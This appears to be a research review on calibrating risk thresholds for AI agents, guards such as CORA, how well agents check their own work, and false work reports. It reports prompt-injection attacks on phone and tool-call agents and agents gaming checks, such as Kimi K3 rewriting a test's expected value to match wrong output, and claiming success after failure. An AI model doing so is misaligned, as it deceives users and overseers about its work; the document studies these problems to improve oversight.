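Each question in these tests has a single answer that the model reaches by reasoning alone. An agent's chance of success also depends on tools, other people's actions and a system that may change while the agent works. An operator who trains an agent this way should therefore measure its calibration and AUROC again on complete tasks before setting a threshold.

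## Can a threshold guarantee a maximum error rate?

A threshold calculated from costs depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of being right, which is often poor. An operator can instead choose a maximum error rate and use past cases to find a threshold that keeps to it. This works even with a badly calibrated risk score, because a poor score leads to more escalations, not more errors. But the guarantee depends on how the operator counts errors, and it holds only if future cases resemble past ones.

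### Finding a threshold from past cases

The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The operator collects *n* past cases, gives each a risk score, and labels the agent's action right or wrong. A case counts as a loss at a given threshold if the agent would have acted alone and been wrong. An escalated case is never a loss. The operator then picks the loosest threshold for which

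(losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the budget, the highest average loss the operator will accept.

Suppose there are ten past cases and the budget is 20%. Each row below shows what happens if the agent acts on every case up to that row's risk score.

| Risk score | Agent's action | Losses so far | (Losses + 1) / 11 | Wrong share of executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Right | 0 | 9.1% | 0% |
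| 0.10 | Right | 0 | 9.1% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Wrong | 1 | 18.2% | 33% |
| 0.20 | Right | 1 | 18.2% | 25% |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 2 | 27.3% | 40% |
| 0.40 | Right | 2 | 27.3% | 33% |
| 0.55 | Right | 2 | 27.3% | 29% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 3 | 36.4% | 38% |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 4 | 45.5% | 44% |
| 0.95 | Wrong | 5 | 54.5% | 50% |

The highest score that fits the budget is 0.20, so the agent acts alone on future cases that score 0.20 or less and escalates the rest.

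The added 1 stands for the next case, which has no label yet, so the formula counts it as a loss, the worst possibility. If the eleven cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new case is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Its expected loss is then at most the average over all eleven, which the formula keeps within 20%. The proof also needs the loss to be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold can never add a loss. Counting the next case as a loss can leave part of the allowed 20% unused, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a way to recover some of it.

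The added 1 also sets a minimum number of labelled cases. With no losses, the left side of the formula is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 cases and a 0.1% budget needs 999. At a 1% budget, each loss the operator wants to tolerate requires another 100 cases. With too few cases, no threshold qualifies and the agent must escalate everything. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averages losses within batches of cases to make the threshold more stable, but the added 1 then stands for a whole batch, so a 1% budget needs at least 99 batches.

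The guarantee applies only to an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is taken over both the new case and the past cases used to set the threshold. An operator whose past cases happen to be unusually easy will get a threshold that is too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a normal curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

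### A limit with a stated probability

An operator calibrates once and wants to know about the threshold that calibration selects. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the true error rate at that threshold is at most α. The operator runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold, starting with the strictest, in an order that must be fixed before seeing the labels. Each test calculates how likely such good results would be if the true error rate were above α. For a 95% guarantee, a threshold passes if this probability is 5% or less. The operator then tests the next one, stopping at the first failure.

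In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 4 of the 400 most confident were wrong, as were 12 of the 600 most confident. Suppose the operator wants at most 3% of released outputs to be wrong, with 95% probability. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of four or fewer errors in 400 would be 0.7%. This is below 5%, so the threshold that releases 400 outputs passes. The chance of 12 or fewer errors in 600 would be 8.8%, so the threshold that releases 600 fails. The operator can therefore release only the 400 most confident outputs without review, even though 2% of the 600 were wrong. With twice as many labelled cases and the same error rates, the second threshold would pass too.

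The extra certainty requires more data. The table compares the smallest samples that can support each limit when the agent makes no errors.

| Limit | Conformal risk control: labelled cases | Learn-then-Test at 95%: labelled cases that the agent would execute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If the agent would execute only a fifth of its actions, 299 executed cases require about 1,500 labelled ones.

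These figures use an exact test for right-or-wrong labels. When losses can take any value between 0 and 1, a general-purpose bound may need far more data. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent whose losses depended on the damage each failure did. The average loss among directly executed actions was 0.48%. Even with 40,000 labelled cases, the bound's allowance for chance was about one percentage point, so the method could not certify any limit below 1.4%.

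### CORA: a guard for phone agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. CORA sits between the agent and the phone and handles each proposed action as follows:

1. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and produces a risk score. It scores the action itself because "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can appear on the same screen.
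2. If the score is within the calibrated threshold, the phone executes the action.
3. If not, a second model, the Diagnostician, describes the risk and chooses a response. It can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reflect and try again, or abort the task.

Both models treat text on the screen as evidence and never as instructions, which protects against messages planted to mislead the agent. In one test, the user asked the agent to share a document containing passwords through a public link, and CORA aborted. In another, the agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button, and CORA asked the user to confirm.

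The researchers also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks are split equally into three types: the user wants something harmful, on-screen content is meant to redirect the agent, or the agent makes a dangerous mistake of its own. The results below are for the harmful tasks. The middle column shows results for the phone agent AutoGLM when a second model approves or blocks each action.

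| Measure | AutoGLM, no guard | AutoGLM with a critic model | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful executed actions, share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.30% | 4.37% |
| Harmful share of executed steps | 6.42% | 7.97% | 5.34% |
| Share of steps executed | 44.4% | 46.5% | 79.8% |
| Choice of response on harmful steps (F1) | 39.6% | 44.2% | 85.3% |

CORA let through slightly more harmful actions per step than AutoGLM did without a guard. It also executed many more steps, so a smaller share of what it executed was harmful. Feng and colleagues call the share of steps executed the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the goal was achieved. They measured task success separately on 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark. CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, but 20 tasks are too few to show a difference.

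The figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. The harmful share of executed steps cannot be lower than the harmful share of all steps, because the same harmful actions are divided by a smaller total. Yet the reported figures for GPT-5 are 0.34% of executed steps and 0.40% of all steps, and the share of executed steps is also the lower figure for Gemini 3 and a keyword filter. At least one measure must have been calculated differently from its definition.

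CORA's clearest advantage is in choosing a response, but the scoring accepts only one response for each type of harm. For the agent's own mistakes, the accepted response is to reflect. The paper presents asking the user to confirm the one-tap purchase as a success, but this scoring would count it as wrong.

Phone-Harm cannot confirm the guarantee either, because its tasks come from a different source than the calibration data. A separate test on 1,075 actions is more relevant. The threshold, calibrated to a 5% budget, let 89.95% of actions through, and harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of all actions tested.

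In another test at the same threshold, the Diagnostician handled the actions the Guardian had stopped. 93.30% of actions went ahead, and the harmful ones among them made up 5.67% of all actions, which is over budget. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 that the Guardian had stopped, and 35 of those were harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold, so an operator who lets a later stage release actions has to include that stage in the calibration.

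### All proposed actions or only executed ones?

Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, including those the Guardian stops. It therefore does not support their statement that a user can set the budget to 1% to ensure that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful".

If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the Guardian lets 200 through, a 1% budget on all proposed actions allows ten harmful ones to be executed, which is 5% of the 200. The harmful share of executed actions can be as high as the budget divided by the share of actions executed. In the ten-case example, the threshold meets a 20% budget, but one of the four executed actions is wrong, which is 25%. The gap was small in CORA's test (2.42% of all actions, 2.7% of executed ones) because the Guardian let nine in ten actions through, but it grows as the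 Guardian lets fewer through.

The two limits correspond to undetected errors per task and the error rate among passed outputs. Conformal risk control cannot simply be applied to the second, because the share of executed actions that are wrong can rise when the threshold gets stricter. In the ten-case table, it rises from 25% at a threshold of 0.20 to 33% at 0.15. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their formula can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the standard method avoids the difficulty by leaving the number of executed actions out of the calculation.

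Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, limits the error rate among executed cases by adding a correction for instability. Let *K* be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is left out of the data. The error rate is then at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1),

where E[*K*] is the average value of *K*. With a 5% target, 1,000 cases and an average *K* of 5, the limit is about 5.9%. The operator has to estimate *K* by resampling the data, and it stays small only if the risk score ranks cases reasonably well. Learn-then-Test needs no such correction, since it can test the error rate among executed cases directly.

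Both methods set the threshold once, but an operator may want to keep checking it as results arrive. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) controls the error rate among executed cases throughout a stream. On a stream of medical exam questions with a 30% error limit, it answered 90.9% of the questions and stayed within the limit in all 20 runs. The limit was easy to meet, because a model that answered every question would have had an error rate slightly below 30%.

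### Budgets for whole runs and for parts of a tool call

CORA evaluates one action at a time, but a per-action limit can still allow a lot of harm over a long task. If harmful executed actions are limited to 1% of proposed actions, a 50-step run can contain 0.5 of them on average, so up to half of all runs could include at least one.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) sets the maximum error rate for whole runs instead. A run fails if any step fails, even when the final answer looks fine. The method gives each step a risk score *S* and combines the scores into 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…, which is high if any step looks risky. For example, steps scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a combined score of 0.32. The system accepts the run if the combined score is below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise it searches again, uses a safer tool or escalates.

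In one simulation with an 8% target, Opoku and Banahene made searches and tools less reliable after calibration. A method that scored only the final answer then accepted failed runs in 10.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for ToolChain-CRC. Nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run, since a simpler version that did this without adjusting for changed conditions reached 0.4%. But ToolChain-CRC intervened in 85% of runs. The 8% target is also a share of all runs, so if only 15% are accepted, more than half of those could fail without exceeding it, although the observed rate was far lower.

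*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in the individual fields of a call. In a payment call, an attacker who plants text in an email can do little damage by changing the message but a great deal by changing the account number. If one error budget covers all fields together, many harmless fields can hide failures in a dangerous one. Target fields, which determine where an action goes, such as the recipient or account, made up about 12% of fields in the tests, so a 1% budget over all fields could allow attackers to control about 8% of target fields. In one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall budget allowed violations in only 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

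Role-stratified control gives each type of field its own threshold and budget. The next table shows averages over six models, based on replays of recorded runs. In the last column, the system replaces a suspicious value with a trusted one instead of blocking the call.

| Method | Attacks that changed a high-risk field | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed, blocking | Tasks completed, replacing |
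|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One budget for all fields | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| One fixed threshold per field | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Role-stratified control | 0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The protection is the strongest of the four, but the agent completes fewer than a third as many tasks with blocking as with no defence. Each role also needs its own labelled data. Credentials were rare, with at most 22 examples per calibration set, so the smallest budget they could support averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. Pooling them with other high-risk fields allowed a 1% guarantee for the pool but not for credentials alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent chose the right tool or left out a necessary action.

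### Error rates that no threshold can reach

Some targets are impossible without heavy escalation, however much data the operator has. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If an agent's raw error rate is μ and the target among released outputs is α, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time needs to withhold at least 15.8% to reach a 5% target. With 1,000 outputs, that means withholding 158 of the 200 wrong ones and no right ones, which leaves 42 errors among 842.

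Real scores do not rank outputs that well. In the earlier example, the operator could reach a 2% error rate by releasing 600 outputs and sending 400 to review, while the minimum number of reviews for that target is 184. A better score could close this gap, but only a more accurate agent can lower the minimum.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate. The tasks included extracting names, answering questions and filling in structured records. Targets ranged from 5% to 20%, with a 10% allowed chance that a guarantee would be false. Three ways of calculating the bound certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations, or 7% to 11%. All the certified combinations met their targets on the main test data. Most of the others failed certification because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. On one set of factual questions they were wrong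 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of answers. These were open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A model with a lower raw error rate would have a lower minimum share of answers to withhold, and the operator can calculate that minimum before calibration.

### What weakens the guarantee

A new model version, a redesigned app or a different mix of customers can make past cases unrepresentative. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset, with a target error rate of 10% among released outputs, and applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help, because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data.

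Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past cases from apps that are common in current use. This can correct for a change in the mix of apps, but not for an app that is missing from the calibration data. They do not claim that it fully restores the guarantee. Opoku and Banahene calculate a margin to add to the target error rate when conditions change. In one test the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, which raises an 8% target to a limit of 75.5% and so rules out very little.

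Collecting new labels and recalibrating is the most dependable remedy, but it can make the agent much less useful. When Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who avoided leaving their exact text in view, an old threshold allowed violations in up to 60% of target fields. Recalibration reduced the average violation rate to 0.04%, but the risk score had become so uninformative that the system interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

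Kotte proves that a system that receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases cannot guarantee its error rate when conditions change arbitrarily. It has to release outputs to detect a change, and those outputs may be wrong. A monitor that received the outcome of every output, including withheld ones, met the target in all 16 transfers by withholding whatever it could not certify. Most operators, however, learn outcomes only for the outputs they escalate.

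The guard can also change conditions. After it blocks an action, the agent may try something that never occurred in the recorded runs, so the operator should calibrate on runs with the guard switched on.

**Dependence between steps.** If the steps in a run tend to succeed or fail together, a thousand steps from 20 runs give little more information than 20 independent cases, which can support an error budget no lower than 4.8%. Feng and colleagues keep related steps in the same part of the data so that near-copies of calibration cases don't appear in the test, but their formula still counts every step. Zhang and colleagues use one randomly chosen step from each run, and Opoku and Banahene count each run once. Both of these approaches allow for dependence within a run, but they require many more runs.

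An agent can meet a 1% budget overall while failing often on refunds or on requests in one language. Separate thresholds solve this only for groups the operator has defined, and each group needs enough labelled data. Twenty groups, each with a 1% budget, require at least 1,980 labelled cases in total, even if none of them is a loss.

Wrong labels can push the true error rate above the limit, because the formula limits only the errors that labellers find. If they miss 39% of wrong actions, as the check in the earlier example did, a 1% limit on labelled errors allows a true rate of about 1.6%. Testing the threshold on more cases with the same kind of labels would not reveal the difference. The LLM judge for Phone-Harm was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence of harm was insufficient, which reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss harmful actions. An operator therefore needs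 an independent audit of the labels before relying on the threshold.

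## How many errors pass an agent's own checks?

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 9.8% of the outputs that passed the check were wrong. Luo and colleagues found almost the same miss and false-alarm rates when ten agents checked their own work, but nearly half of the outputs that passed were wrong.

### Grading the first complete solution

By the time an agent stops, it may have checked and rewritten its work several times, so the final result reveals little about any one check. Luo and colleagues therefore went back to the moment when each agent first had a complete solution. They used TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer's terminal, and collected three runs per task from each model. They analysed each run in four steps:

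1. Three LLM judges read the log and marked the command after which the agent first had something it could have submitted, right or wrong.
2. The judges recorded whether the agent's first round of checks on that solution found an error, found none or gave no usable result. They did not see the official score.
3. As with the Coq proof described earlier, the researchers replayed the run up to the marked command and ran the benchmark's official test.
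4. They compared the official verdict with the result of the agent's own check, then looked at whether the final solution was right.

| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Right solutions that passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
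| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Agents almost always check their work, although Terminus-2, the program that connected the models to the terminal, includes no instruction to do so. A check that signals an error is usually right, but a check that passes is right only slightly more than half the time.

Two labelling rules affect these figures. A check that succeeded counted as a pass even if it was as narrow as confirming that a file existed, so the 99.5% includes some very weak checks. A check counted as finding an error if its output contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction at first, so the share of errors that agents noticed may be lower than 61.4%.

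The figures also cover only the first round of checks, and agents fix some errors later. GPT-5.5 got 49.2% of its first solutions right and 78.7% of its final ones, a gain of 29.5 percentage points. Repairing errors it detected in the first round accounts for about 19 of those points. Most of the remaining 10 or so must come from errors that the first round missed, which suggests that the agent eventually fixed about two in five of those missed errors. Across the ten models, accuracy rose from 31.9% for first complete solutions to 57.3% for final ones. Continuing to work on a solution is therefore worthwhile, even though passing the agent's own checks is weak evidence that the solution is right.

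The labels are less certain than the official grades. All three judges agreed on when the first solution was complete in 74% of runs and on the result of the check in 85%. A majority vote settled most of the rest. Replays failed in 2% of cases, too few to change the averages much. But 15% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs never reached a complete solution, so its results leave out many of its failures. All the runs used Terminus-2, and agents might check their work differently with other software.

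### Why similar checks can leave 10% or 48% of passed work wrong

The difference comes from how much of the work was wrong before the check. The table below applies the study's average rates to 1,000 first solutions and counts the few checks without a usable result as passes.

| | Earlier example | First solutions in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 800 | 319 |
| Wrong before the check | 200 | 681 |
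| Right and passed | 720 | 288 |
| Wrong and passed | 78 | 263 |
| Wrong share of passed outputs | 78 / 798 = 9.8% | 263 / 551 = 47.7% |

Luo and colleagues' own figure is 48.5%, because they averaged the percentages of the ten models.

This is the base-rate effect, and it is easiest to see with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by

miss rate / share of right outputs that pass,

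which is about 0.39 / 0.90, or 0.43, in both columns. In the example, the odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25, and fall to 0.11. In the study, they start at 681 to 319, or 2.13, and fall to 0.91.

To reduce the share of passed solutions that are wrong to 5%, the agents in the study would have to detect about 98% of their errors instead of 61%. Alternatively, they could keep the same check and get about nine in ten solutions right before checking.

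The stronger models generally caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, detected 69.8%. Yet 64.2% of the solutions that passed GPT-5.5's own check were right, compared with 29.8% for Qwen, because Qwen had got only 12.0% of its first solutions right. The stronger models probably make fewer of the blunders that a quick check exposes, so their remaining errors are harder to find. An agent's miss rate can therefore rise after an upgrade even if its delivered work improves.

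Errors that remain at the end of a job are even harder to detect. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features. Each agent built each feature in two to ten stages, extending its own code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agent did not see the results.

When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the new code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.4% for all stages. Opus 5.5's code passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of cases when its own last test passed and 68.1% when that test failed, so the last test was almost useless for predicting whether the code would pass. One likely reason is that the agent has already fixed the errors its tests could find, leaving only those the tests miss.

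The outcome of the previous stage was far more informative. The agent's next self-test passes were wrong 28.7% of the time if that stage had passed the hidden tests and 75.5% of the time if it had failed them. Agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An operator who has agents extend their own work should therefore have someone independently grade each stage before the next begins.

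### Tests that cannot find the error

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent checked and submitted a program that then failed an independent evaluation. The programs performed finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures respond to loads. A run could have several of the faults below.

| Fault in the agent's checking | Share of the failed runs | Example |
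|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also have |
| Tests share the program's mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results |
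| The agent changes the test or explains the result away | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent edits the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a calculation after its tests had passed and submitted the untested version |
| Tests are too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

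These shares are approximate because three LLM judges assigned identical labels in only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the others. The analysis covers only failures. Agents that succeeded may have tested just as narrowly, so the table does not show how often narrow testing leads to a wrong result.

A mistake that an agent makes in both its code and its tests is especially hard to fix because more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. Kimi K3's program passed all its own tests but failed four of the five independent ones. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet, and in another 12 it implied that expectation. In those 46 stages, the agents had the information they needed but got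 the requirement wrong in both the code and the tests.

Repeated revision can make this worse by bringing the code and tests into agreement. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes agents that improve both in a loop. Most of their failures were programs that passed the agents' own tests but failed hidden ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports a similar habit, which it calls "confirmatory self-testing", in agents that write programs to grade other agents' work. In eight of the 16 cases it examined, the grading program contained an unjustified restriction, and the agent tested the program only on solutions that the restriction allowed.

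One possible remedy is to write the tests from the specification without looking at the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried this with four models. Their test suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs, depending on the model, but only 30% to 56% of the suites passed a correct program written by people. The lower rejection rates are imprecise because one model had wrong programs in only seven repositories. Still, the results suggest that separating the tests from the code is not enough if the same model can misread the specification when writing both.

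A better way to assess a test is to break the program deliberately and see whether the test fails. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this with a function that processes email. GPT-5.4 had written a test using messages the function had already processed, for which the correct result was zero. The researchers replaced the whole function with a single line that always returned zero, and the test still passed.

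Agents also dismiss failing tests. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older fault. It had run the same test on the original code to check this in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

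### Checking the steps or not looking again

An agent can also complete each step correctly and still fail the task. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms on 30 simulated tasks, such as standing dominoes in a chain. One experiment added automatic checks on whether each grasp and placement had worked. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, but giving the agent the results left task success unchanged at 73.3%. When the system also retried failed actions, success was 66.7%, a difference of only four runs with 60 runs per condition.

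The checks reduced the share of failed runs that agents declared complete from 87.5% to 81.2% with reports and to 75.0% with retries. But the checks could not establish whether the whole arrangement would work. In a run on a physical robot, Claude placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and wrongly declared the task complete.

In the simulated tasks, 26.0% of Claude's completion claims and 21.8% of GPT-6 Astra's were false. On the 23 tasks where a picture can show the outcome, Claude made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation, compared with 92.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The same figures for true claims would help show how much another observation matters.

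Often, though, the agent already had evidence of its failure. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the instructions and the agent's last camera images, without the rest of the run. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude's false claims of success and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's, while accepting at least 95% of each agent's true completions. So GPT-6 Astra could recognise most of the failures it had missed while doing the tasks. In one run, the agent noted that a domino had fallen, then declared the task complete. Taking another look may help less than judging the images without the task history.

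On websites, agents often treat a confirmation message as proof that an action worked. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, once normally and once with something changed. In one type of change, the site returned a forged success response and saved nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro received this response after submitting a request to return an item, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status, which would have shown that nothing had changed.

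Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs with forged responses, with rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The same agents failed about 44% of tasks on the unmodified sites, so the forgeries did not cause all these failures. Across all types of change, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed.

On a sample of 140 tasks, people's success rate on the first attempt fell 10 points, from 76.4% on normal sites to 66.4% on altered ones, while the agents' average drop on the full set was 22.9 points. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the researchers altered the sites to cause trouble. An operator can still run the same test by modifying a copy of a system so that it discards a change but reports success.

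### Training agents to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve self-checking through training. In ordinary distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from complete runs by a stronger "teacher". This trains the student to check the teacher's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's own.

Their alternative, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), has the student produce the first complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over on the same machine with instructions to check the work, repair it and check it again. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the official test, deleted the special instructions from them and trained the student on just the teacher's part.

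The deleted instructions address most of the faults that Hamdi and colleagues found. Under those instructions, the teacher had to work from the original requirements and ignore evidence from before the last relevant change, and it could never derive an expected result from the solution it was checking. If a check failed, the teacher had to determine whether the fault was in the solution or in the check before changing anything.

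Each student trained on about 7,500 runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that were not in the training data.

| Student model | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary distillation | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
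| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Ordinary distillation | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Ordinary distillation | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

SCVD did better than ordinary distillation in every comparison and largely avoided the damage that ordinary distillation did to software repair. A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-9B supports the idea that student models should practise on their own mistakes. The teacher wrote the continuations in both conditions. The trained model completed 33.3% of tasks when the student had written the first solutions, compared with 29.2% when the teacher had written them.

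On average, SCVD raised task success by 12.7 points, of which 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from detecting and repairing errors afterwards. Because the 7.2 points combine detection and repair, the trained agents did not necessarily miss a smaller share of their errors.

A solution that passes an agent's check is more likely to be right when the agent's first solutions are better, even if the check itself doesn't change. The three students' first solutions were right 17.7% of the time before training and 23.2% after. With a check that had the ten models' average miss and false-alarm rates, this improvement would raise the share of passed solutions that are right from about 34% to 41%.

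## Can an agent's own account of its work be trusted?

After checking its work, an agent usually writes a closing message or report, which may be all the recipient reads. A developer may accept a change because the agent reported it as finished, and a second agent that resumes the job may have no other account of what the first one did.

### Wrong work and wrong reports

An agent can do good work and still report it falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The files existed, but the correct total was 10. An agent can also fail at a task and report the failure truthfully, as when an airline agent cannot issue a refund and tells the customer so.

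Researchers count at least three kinds of false or misleading report:

- In a false success, the claim conflicts with the state of the system, as when a customer reads that a refund is on its way and the database contains none.
- In an overclaim, the agent reports work that its own log shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Its conclusions may still be right.
- In an unsupported claim, the agent asserts more than its records establish. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then reported that the plugin should start normally.

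A report can belong to one of these groups and not the others. In the website experiments, for example, an agent that relied on a forged confirmation produced a false success, although its report matched its records.

### Success claimed after failure

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two public benchmarks. One is τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, an online shop or a phone company. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families and sorted the 1,730 failed runs with a text search of their closing messages. A message counted as a claim of success if it contained a phrase such as "has been processed", as an honest failure if it contained one such as "I cannot", and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither. Human reviewers checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5%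 of them.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that every successful run also ended with a claim of success. It is the column closest to what a customer experiences. Roughly one in nine airline and retail customers who were told their problem was solved still had the problem.

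The share of failures that were false successes differed widely among models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani left out two of the four agent designs, which never wrote "fail", and all runs that stopped without writing anything. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agents had recorded success 1,425 times (75.8%). If the 1,042 runs with no entry from the two remaining designs also count as failures, the share falls to 49%.

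The AppWorld agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, but the problem persists in newer ones. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%.

The low telecom figure suggests that agents make fewer false claims when the customer can check what they say. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated phone customer 30 tools for inspecting and changing the phone, while airline and retail customers have none. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal can contradict the agent before the conversation ends.

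Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom differs in other ways. Its tasks are about troubleshooting, a program generated them, and they are scored differently. The simulated customer makes errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail. The text search may also work less well in telecom, since several of its phrases concern refunds, orders and reservations. And telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the customer's tools.

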